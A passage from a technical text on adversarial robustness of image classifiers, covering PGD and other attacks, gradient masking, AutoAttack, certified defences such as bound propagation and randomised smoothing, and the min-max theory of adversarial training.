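In a network, the signs of the loss gradient can change as the input moves. The earlier one-number classifier, with score $|x'-0.3|-0.1$ and correct label +1, is wrong only between 0.2 and 0.4. At $x=0$ the loss rises to the right, so FGSM with ε = 0.5 moves straight to 0.5, where the classifier is correct, and misses the errors in between.

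Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For the l-infinity norm, the projection clips each value to its permitted range. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100, ε is 8, and the search starts at 105. If the gradient stays positive, a step of 2 raises the value to 107. The next step would raise it to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. For the l2 norm, the projection scales down any change longer than ε until its length is ε. With either norm, the attacker must also keep the values within the range of a real image.

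PGD finds the one-number classifier's errors in two steps with a step size of 0.1, but with a step size of 0.5 it alternates between 0 and 0.5 and never finds them. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that PGD on real networks is also sensitive to the step size and the number of steps.

The starting point matters too, since a search that climbs from one place may stop at a low peak. Attackers therefore start from a random point in the ball, repeat the search from other random points, and count the image as broken if any search finds an error. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network trained against PGD, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3:

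| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

All these figures describe the same network, and each is a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy. FGSM was enough to break an undefended network, cutting its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, but for this network it gives an estimate of robust accuracy more than six points higher than the strongest attack does.

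Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At an epsilon of 8/255, FGSM reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with seven steps to 50.0% and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. Each step moved a value by 2 on the 0–255 scale, so seven steps cover a distance of 14, while the permitted range is 16 wide. Even if the gradient always pointed the right way, about one value in eight would start too far from the best edge to reach it in seven steps, whereas 20 steps are enough from any starting point.

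### Why the choice of objective changes the search

Cross-entropy and the lead of a wrong label over the correct one have their maxima at different points, and cross-entropy can also be harder to maximize by gradient ascent. With two labels and a margin $m$, the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has size $1/(1+e^m)$. This is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.00005 at a margin of 10 and about $10^{-87}$ at a margin of 200. In 32-bit arithmetic the last figure rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move.

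Multiplying a network's scores by a large constant can create this situation without removing any adversarial examples. The gap between scores is computed directly from them, so its slope doesn't vanish. Uesato and colleagues therefore attack this gap, which behaves more linearly than the probabilities do.

The advantage of a margin loss over cross-entropy depends on the network. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps on a margin loss, slightly higher than after 20 steps on cross-entropy. Networks trained against PGD tend to be less confident, so the gradient of their cross-entropy is less likely to vanish.

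### What 100,000 restarts can show

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image and found scattered peaks with similar losses. The pattern was the same for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. The experiment was also a check on whether PGD gets close to the true maximum.

From these results, the researchers conjectured that PGD is close to the best possible attack that uses only gradients. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand other such attacks.

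The experiment limits how common a higher peak could be. If more than 3 in 100,000 starting points led to one, the searches would have had a 95% chance of finding it. But the usual CIFAR-10 ball contains about $10^{3780}$ images, so even a far smaller share could be an enormous number of images. A peak might also be surrounded by flat ground, where no gradient leads to it. All the searches used the same method, so they would all tend to miss such a peak.

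Attack runs that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they cause a misclassification. When the worst point in a ball lies close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss decides whether the attack succeeds. On the MNIST network, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

Uesato and colleagues looked for adversarial inputs that PGD misses, using SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradient. SPSA picks a random direction in which every pixel value goes up or down by the same small amount, shifts the image slightly in that direction and in the opposite one, and compares the network's loss on the two results. Averaging many comparisons gives an estimate of the gradient. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, which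 supports the conjecture for adversarially trained networks.

### Obscurity: the risk an attack misses

For other defences the same test gave very different results. Uesato and colleagues distinguish the true adversarial risk from the *surrogate adversarial risk*, the average loss at the inputs that one particular attack finds. They call the difference the classifier's *obscurity* to that attack:

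$$\text{obscurity}(f,a) = R_{\text{adv}}(f) - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f,a(x),y)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

A larger test set reduces the random error in an ordinary test error, but it doesn't correct the downward bias of a surrogate adversarial risk. Calculating the obscurity (the true risk minus the surrogate) exactly requires knowing the true risk, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound. If one attack gives an adversarial error of 25% and another gives 90%, the obscurity to the first is at least 65 percentage points.

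A common cause of obscurity is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients vanish or mislead without removing the adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues repeated the kind of test that the inventors of several defences had used, and then attacked each defence as a complete system:

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
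|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

PixelDefend adjusts each image before classification so that a generative model assigns it a higher probability. The adjustment takes many steps, and the gradient shrinks to almost zero as it is propagated back through them. JPEG compression rounds numbers off, which leaves no useful gradient. SPSA got past both defenses because it only compares the final losses.

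The denoiser, a neural network that cleans up the image before it reaches the classifier, had won a competition for defences, but it did not mask its gradients. The earlier test had used images made to fool the classifier alone, in the hope that they would also fool the two networks together. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through both networks at once, and accuracy fell to zero. For random resizing, they followed the gradient of the average loss over the random choices.

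To detect adversarial examples, a related method flags images that have low probability under the same generative model. It flagged 99.7% of the images that PGD produced and 1% of ordinary images. It flagged none of the adversarial images when the attacker also searched for high probability.

### AutoAttack and attacks on a particular defence

Researchers who propose a defence also choose how hard to attack it. AutoAttack reduces that freedom with a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, which is PGD with momentum and an automatic rule for the step size. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error by repeatedly approximating the decision boundary near the current point as flat. Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. It is weaker than APGD on most networks, but it can succeed when gradients are misleading. An image counts towards robust accuracy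 only if all four attacks fail on it.

A fixed procedure can also stop too early. When Liang and colleagues ran APGD and FAB for longer on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 ImageNet images, the best results often came after AutoAttack's default step limit. This doesn't show how many errors the default search misses, because a higher loss doesn't always mean another error.

RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 44.04% for Mądry's network under AutoAttack, down from 45.8% in the original paper. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 87.14% on the leaderboard and 87.3% in the paper. The two sets of results may come from slightly different copies of the network, so the stronger attack may not explain the whole drop.

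The leaderboard also has a column for the best-known robust accuracy, which uses any stronger result available. For eleven entries, the inventors added a further attack that targets particular wrong labels. It lowered the AutoAttack figure by at most 0.13 percentage points, which suggests that AutoAttack measures conventional networks fairly consistently. Defences with unusual components fare worse under adaptive evaluation, in which someone designs an attack specifically for them.

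| Defence added to an existing network | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse takes a trained network and replaces internal values close to their average with that average. Small changes to those values then have no effect, which also flattens the gradient. The adapted attack runs APGD on the real network but computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the flat step. MeanSparse seemed to add 1.6 percentage points to the stronger network's accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy under the adapted attack is 0.6 points below the figure for the network without it. For the neural ODE block, which passes values through a differential equation,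 images made to fool the original network removed the apparent gain.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the networks without the additions have not faced attacks designed for them. Still, all three additions look helpful under AutoAttack but harmful in the best-known figures. The leaderboard's robust accuracies are best read as upper limits, which are looser for designs that interfere with gradients.

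### Certificates from intervals and lines

A certificate must cover every point in the ball, including those that no search visits. A small example shows how the main methods do this. Suppose the input is a single number, $x=0$, with correct label +1, and the score at a perturbed input $x'$ is $0.5-|x'|$. A network can compute $|x'|$ as the sum of two ReLU neurons, $h_1=\max(0,x')$ and $h_2=\max(0,-x')$. With ε = 0.3, the lowest score in the ball is 0.2, which is positive, so every point in the ball is classified correctly.

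Interval bound propagation goes through the network layer by layer, recording the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. Here each neuron lies between 0 and 0.3, so their sum is at most 0.6 and the score is at least −0.1. The method therefore fails to certify a safe input, because it allows both neurons to equal 0.3 at once, although one needs $x'=0.3$ and the other needs $x'=-0.3$. The logistic loss on the unaltered input is 0.474, the true adversarial loss is 0.598, and the interval bound is 0.744.

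A convex relaxation gives a tighter bound by recording how each neuron depends on the input. A ReLU's graph is bent, but between −0.3 and 0.3 it lies below a straight line joining its two ends:

$$h_1 \le \frac{x'+0.3}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{-x'+0.3}{2}$$

When we add the two limits, $x'$ cancels and the sum is at most 0.3. The score is then at least 0.2, which is its exact minimum. In a large network, the straight lines usually leave some slack, which builds up over the layers.

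Branch and bound removes the slack by splitting the problem. If $x'\ge 0$, the second neuron is off, and interval arithmetic alone bounds the sum by 0.3. The same bound holds for $x'\le 0$. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an adversarial example, but the number of cases can double with each undecided neuron. The best tools in the 2026 verification competition, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, combined linear bounds with this kind of splitting (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

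Verifiers sometimes run out of time. In one test, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images and several networks designed for certification. Two of them faced l-infinity changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

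The time limit may be why the wider network looks less robust. If the verifier had proved the networks robust on every undecided case, the wider one would have the higher robust accuracy, at 74.61% against 72.62%.

### Certificates from slopes and votes

Two other methods avoid a search through the neurons. The first limits how steeply the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant $K$ in the l2 norm if moving the input by a distance $d$ never moves the list of scores by more than $Kd$. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,Kd$, so if the top score is ahead of the next by $g$, the label cannot change within a distance of

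$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

A lead of 0.4 with $K=1$ certifies a radius of 0.28, and computing this radius takes one run of the network. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid $K$, but for an ordinary network the product is usually so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can stretch distances, which makes $K$ at most 1.

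The second is randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described earlier. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share $p$ of the noise, more than half, leads to the winning label. Moving the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case the decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move, and the winning label keeps its majority up to a distance of

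$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and $p=0.99$, the certified l2 radius is 1.16.

Sampling gives only an estimate of $p$, so the radius also depends on the number of copies. At 99.9% confidence and with σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies a radius of 1.23, and one of 100,000 copies certifies 1.91. The method treats the original network as a black box, so it works with any architecture and scales to large networks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that it usually needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. The certificate applies only to the vote, so the original network may be as fragile as before.

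All these methods can show that a label is stable without showing that it is right. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the classifier also labels correctly.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely improved at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reached 35.84% with a ReLU network, 0.32 percentage points above the best earlier ReLU result they list. SortNet, an older design with a built-in Lipschitz limit, still leads their comparison with 40.39%. The best networks on RobustBench keep more than 70% accuracy under attack at the same budget, but that accuracy is not proven.

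Progress has been faster for small l2 balls. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters. Using synthetic training images, it certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 radius of 36/255, compared with 78.3% for a leading 2025 design.

| Dataset | Ball | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
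| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | l2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The l2 radius of 36/255 is a modest target. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. An l2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74, about twelve times as large, to cover the whole l-infinity ball of radius 8/255.

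A proof's reliability also depends on the software that produces it. Most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results, so an input very close to the decision boundary can get a different label on different hardware. The 2026 competition recorded wrong or unsupported answers from eight of its 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and another leading tool had 94.

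### How far apart the two bounds are

One small network on RobustBench has both a lower and an upper bound on its adversarial error. The network, which was trained for verification, labels 44.73% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a radius of 8/255, a proof guarantees correct labels for 32.24% of the test images, and 32.64% are still labeled correctly under AutoAttack. Its adversarial error on the test set is therefore between 67.36% and 67.76%, with about 40 of the 10,000 images undecided. Estimating the error over the whole data distribution from a random sample of 10,000 images adds an uncertainty of about 0.5 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between the bounds.

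Melis and colleagues report both bounds for a pair of networks with the same architecture. They trained the first against PGD and then used it as a teacher for the second, which they trained for certification:

| Network at 8/255 | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| Student | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |

The student's bracket is less than one percentage point wide, while the teacher's is about 42 points wide. The figure of about 0% comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. With so few images, the certified accuracy could be as high as about 26%.

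The teacher's true robust accuracy is probably much closer to 42% than to zero. Different attacks tend to give similar results on networks trained this way, and the verifier's failure to prove robustness within a time limit is only weak evidence that an adversarial example exists. But nobody has proved that the true figure is near 42%. The student has a stronger guarantee, though it is almost 20 points less accurate on unaltered images.

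## Training as a min-max problem

Attacks and certificates estimate the adversarial risk of a finished classifier. Training a classifier to have a low adversarial risk means choosing its parameters θ to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, is the search for the worst input in each ball, and the outer minimisation is the choice of parameters. Ordinary training has only the outer problem, and its inputs stay the same. In the min-max problem, every change to the parameters can change which input in each ball is the worst.

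### From Wald to neural networks

The idea of minimising a maximum is much older than neural networks. In papers of 1939 and 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision rule whose largest risk is smallest. The maximum runs over the states of the world that the statistician cannot rule out. Robust optimisation, which became its own field in the 1970s, applies the same principle to planning and engineering. A planner who knows only a range for each cost looks for the plan that does best under the worst costs in those ranges.

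Machine learning researchers took up the idea with support vector machines, linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor connected worst-case changes to the training inputs with the penalty on large weights already used to prevent overfitting.

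In 2015, two groups, led by Ruitong Huang and Uri Shaham, applied a version of the min-max problem to neural networks. Both relied on one-step attacks, which treat the loss as linear within the ball. Shaham's group reported 70% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.7, but this measured only performance against the one-step attack FGSM. Mądry and colleagues point out that no classifier can be robust at that budget, because 0.5 is enough to turn every image grey.

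Mądry and colleagues credit the formula to Wald. They used it to put attacks and defences in one framework, where attacks are methods for solving the inner problem and adversarial training is a method for solving the outer one. They also argued, from the restart experiment described earlier, that PGD solves the inner problem well enough to be used in training. Huang's group had considered the inner problem too difficult.

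### The training loop

Training against PGD repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of $B$ labelled training images.
2. For each image $x_i$, pick a random starting point in its epsilon ball.
3. Run $K$ steps of PGD from there with θ held fixed, and call the end point $x_i^{\text{adv}}$.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at each end point, using the original label and treating the end point as a constant.
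5. Update the parameters with learning rate η, and return to step 1:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)$$

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 attack steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of size 2/255. Each attack step and each parameter update requires a gradient computation, so a CIFAR-10 update takes eight, compared with one in ordinary training. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

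They trained two CIFAR-10 networks in three ways. The wide network has ten times as many filters per layer as the simple one.

| Network | Training images | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
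| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM images did better on those images than on unaltered ones, yet PGD fooled them every time. When epsilon is large, a network can learn to recognise the narrow range of changes FGSM produces, so the training loss falls while the adversarial risk stays high. When epsilon is small, the loss is often close to linear within the ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

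Widening the PGD-trained network raised its accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on unaltered images and by 2.1 points under PGD. Size mattered more for the smallest networks. The researchers started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling it. With ordinary training, even small networks became useful classifiers, but small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on the attacked training images fell. A boundary that separates whole cubes around the training points has to be more complicated than one that separates only the points, and a small network may be unable to represent it.

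When Mądry and colleagues examined their robust MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters set every pixel below some threshold to zero, so changes of up to 0.3 to a dark enough pixel never reach the next layer. When they built such features by hand and trained without attacks, simple PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

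They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach", which has proved truer of MNIST than of CIFAR-10. Most later methods keep the training loop but change parts of it. For example, TRADES changes the loss, and Robey and colleagues give the attacker a separate objective.

### Linear models, where the maximum disappears

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer: the attacker lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. Substituting this into the logistic loss leaves an ordinary minimisation:

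$$\min_{w,b}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*}\big)\Big]$$

The epsilon ball no longer needs to be searched, and the objective is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

The formula resembles a common way to prevent overfitting, which adds a multiple of the norm to the average loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big)\Big]+\lambda\|w\|_*$$

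The adversarial term sits inside the loss, while the ordinary penalty is added to it. Suppose $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=1$. The adversary then raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.018 for an example with a margin of 5, and from 5.01 to 6.00 for an example with a margin of −5. The ordinary penalty, with λ equal to ε, adds 1 to the objective whatever the margins are. Adversarial training therefore penalizes weights most when they leave examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and very little when examples are correctly classified by a large margin.

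The two objectives also differ in their effect on the scale of the weights. If every training example has a positive margin even after the attack, then doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles the worst-case margins and lowers the adversarial loss. The weights can therefore grow without bound while their direction converges. A penalty outside the loss stops this growth, because beyond some point larger weights raise the penalty more than they lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy drew much the same contrast in 2014.

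Xu, Caramanis and Mannor identified an adversary that corresponds exactly to the ordinary penalty. Their attacker can move the training examples by a total distance of at most $C$, divided among them in any way. With the hinge loss, moving an example by a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $d\|w\|_*$, so the total loss can rise by at most $C\|w\|_*$. If no linear classifier separates the training data, at least one example is always misclassified, and the attacker reaches this limit by moving that example the full distance $C$. The worst-case total is then the ordinary total hinge loss plus $C\|w\|_*$, with the norm outside the hinge loss. Adversarial risk instead limits how far each example can move separately, which puts the norm inside the hinge loss.

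### Danskin's theorem

A neural network has no such formula, so the training loop must find the gradient of a maximum another way. The parameters affect the worst-case loss directly, and they also affect which input is worst. Step 4 of the loop leaves out the second effect. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s justifies this.

Let $S$ be a nonempty compact set of perturbations, such as the closed epsilon ball, and let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss at parameters θ and perturbation δ. Suppose that $g$ is continuous, that it is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that the gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$ is continuous in θ and δ together. Write $\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S}g(\theta,\delta)$, and let $S^*(\theta)$ be the set of all the perturbations that attain this maximum. Then φ has a directional derivative in every direction $h$, given by

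$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t}=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\ h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$$

If $S^*(\theta)$ contains only one perturbation, $\delta^*$, then φ is differentiable at θ and $\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$.

For a very small step along $h$, only the perturbations that already tie for the worst loss can affect the maximum, and the one whose loss rises fastest determines the maximum's rate of change. If there is only one worst perturbation, we can hold it fixed and differentiate as usual, as in step 4.

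People often quote the theorem without the condition. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states it as the rule that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the optimum. The paper does warn that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the reason it gives is that PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

That second problem can also spoil a training step. Liang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the loss is largest at $x'=1$ but is also flat at $x'=0$, so a search can stop at $x'=0$. The gradient with respect to the parameter is zero at that point, so training stalls even though the worst-case loss could still fall. To address the possibility that PGD stops at a lower peak, Mądry and colleagues apply the theorem to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. The update then makes progress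 against attacks confined to that region, but not necessarily against attacks elsewhere in the ball.

### A step that makes the worst case worse

Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a small enough step against the gradient at any maximiser $\bar\delta$ lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. The earlier example of two tied points shows that this can fail, and Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (2023).

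With $h$ as the gradient at $\bar\delta$, the proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along $h$ at a rate of at least $\|h\|^2$, then wrongly concludes that it must fall along $-h$. That would follow for a differentiable function, but the worst-case loss is a maximum, which may not be differentiable and can rise in both directions. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a set of lecture slides by one of Latorre's co-authors, gives the shortest counterexample. If the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1 and the loss is θδ, the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ maximises the loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but moving θ in either direction from zero raises |θ|.

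With two parameters, there can be a direction that lowers the worst-case loss but can't be found from any single attack. Suppose two perturbations tie for the worst loss, and their losses have gradients $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(-0.5,1)$ with respect to the parameters. A small step of $t$ times a direction $h$ changes these losses by $t\,a\cdot h$ and $t\,b\cdot h$, and the worst-case loss changes by the larger of the two.

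| Direction $h$ | Change in first loss | Change in second loss | Change in the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-a=(-1,0)$ | $-t$ | $+0.5t$ | $+0.5t$ |
| $-b=(0.5,-1)$ | $+0.5t$ | $-1.25t$ | $+0.5t$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | $-t$ | $-0.5t$ | $-0.5t$ |

A step against the gradient for either perturbation the attack might return raises the maximum loss, but a step along (−1, −1) lowers both losses. The shortest vector on the line segment between the gradients $a$ and $b$ is (4/13, 6/13). Moving against it gives the steepest descent and lowers both losses at the same rate.

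An exact tie between two perturbations is a coincidence, but near-ties cause the same trouble because real steps have a finite size. If the second loss starts below the first by less than $0.5t$, a step of $-ta$ still raises the maximum. The restart experiment suggests that near-ties are common.

Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several strong attacks on each batch and looks for an update direction that reduces the loss on all of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version for text classifiers that uses a finite set of attacks to approximate the full set of maximisers. On a small synthetic problem, DDi found better directions than PGD training did. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues tested it on networks that fit the theory, with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and without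 batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using batch averages. With DDi, robustness rose faster early in training, and training was more stable.

On networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most people use, PGD training still did better. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge this and add that current theory cannot explain it. Cevher goes further and says in his slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. One possible reason is that each update averages the gradients of a batch of images, and each image gets a new random start every time it is used, so training responds to many of the tied peaks over many updates. In the example above, a step against the average of $a$ and $b$ lowers both losses. Nobody has shown that this is why PGD training works. The training curves of Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on attacked images fell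 steadily, gave them better support than the corollary did.

### The order of play

In the zero-sum game between attacker and defender, the order of play matters. The defender commits to the parameters θ first, and the attacker sees them before picking the perturbation δ. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could adapt to the attack, so the loss would be the same or lower:

$$\max_\delta\min_\theta\ g(\theta,\delta)\ \le\ \min_\theta\max_\delta\ g(\theta,\delta)$$

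At a saddle point, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and when one exists, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Mądry and colleagues call their formula a "saddle point problem", but its solution need not be a saddle point.

The min-max solution is not always an equilibrium between the attacker and the defender, who chooses the model's parameters. Suppose a model with one parameter, $\theta$, predicts $\theta+x'$ for an input $x'$. The only training input is 0, with a target of 0, and the attacker can shift it by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. With squared error, the loss is $(\theta+\delta)^2$ and the worst-case loss is $(|\theta|+1)^2$, which has its minimum of 1 at $\theta = 0$. But if the attacker commits to $\delta = 1$, the defender can reduce the loss to 0 by switching to $\theta = -1$. This game therefore has no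 equilibrium in which both players make fixed choices.

How far each player moves in a turn also matters. Suppose both players always give their best response to the other's last move, starting from θ = 0.5. The attacker picks δ = 1, the defender answers with θ = −1, the attacker switches to δ = −1, and the defender moves to θ = 1. This cycle repeats forever, and the worst-case loss is 4 after every move by the defender. If the defender instead takes a small gradient step each turn, with a learning rate of 0.1, θ goes from 0.5 to 0.2, −0.04, 0.168 and −0.066, and keeps oscillating near the optimum, θ = 0. A learning rate of 0.01 would eventually keep θ within about 0.02 of the optimum.

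*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that best responses can fail in this way for linear classifiers too. The defender trains a support vector machine with a penalty on the squared weights. Each input value, or feature, has mean $\mu_j$ for one label and $-\mu_j$ for the other, and the features are independent given the label. A feature counts as non-robust if the l-infinity budget is at least $|\mu_j|$, which lets the attacker push its mean to zero or past it.

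Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.2 for the label +1 and −0.2 for the label −1, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. If the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the two means to −0.3 and 0.3. This reverses the feature's correlation with the label, so a defender who retrains fully on the shifted data gives it a negative or zero weight. If the weight is negative, the attacker reverses the shift, the means become 0.7 and −0.7, and the next weight is positive or zero. Balcan and colleagues prove that with enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge. In a synthetic experiment, the classifier trained this way labelled every unaltered input correctly, but an attack within the budget could make it mislabel any of them.

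Unlike the one-number game, this game has an equilibrium, and the classifier is the same in every equilibrium, with zero weight on every non-robust feature. The attacker shifts the example feature by exactly 0.2, so its mean is zero for both labels. The defender then gains nothing by using the feature, and while its weight is zero, the attacker gains nothing by changing the shift. Alternating best responses don't reach this equilibrium because all shifts are equally good for the attacker when the weight is zero, and an attacker that always uses the full budget never chooses the 0.2 shift that would keep the weight there. Putting the exact worst case into the objective, as in the linear formula above, avoids the problem. Balcan and colleagues prove that minimising the resulting function also gives non-robust features zero weight.

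The theorem assumes that the defender retrains fully after every attack, whereas the standard loop takes one small step, so the theorem is more a warning about the general approach than a description of PGD training. The standard loop can also cycle for a different reason. An update that lowers the adversarial loss on one batch can raise it on another, and the update on the second batch can then undo the first. In bad cases, these conflicts make gradient descent cycle, and even the training loss fails to converge. Putting the conflicting examples in the same batch can help, because a single update then has to balance them.

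No general method is likely to avoid all such failures. In a talk on his work with Robey and colleagues, Volkan Cevher cited a result by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis that, for min-max problems with smooth objectives, deciding whether even an approximate solution exists is NP-hard. Approximate local solutions always exist when the approximation is coarse enough, but finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. These results concern the hardest objectives, and the losses of trained networks may be much easier.

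### How the parameters move

Theorists have proved that adversarial training of very wide networks with suitable starting weights reaches a small training error against the attack it uses. The proof does not guarantee a small error against stronger attacks. Less is known about how training progresses, but the evidence suggests that it is less steady than ordinary training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the gradients are larger and vary more from example to example, which slows down the usual optimiser. Two analyses from 2026 explain part of this for models simple enough to solve.

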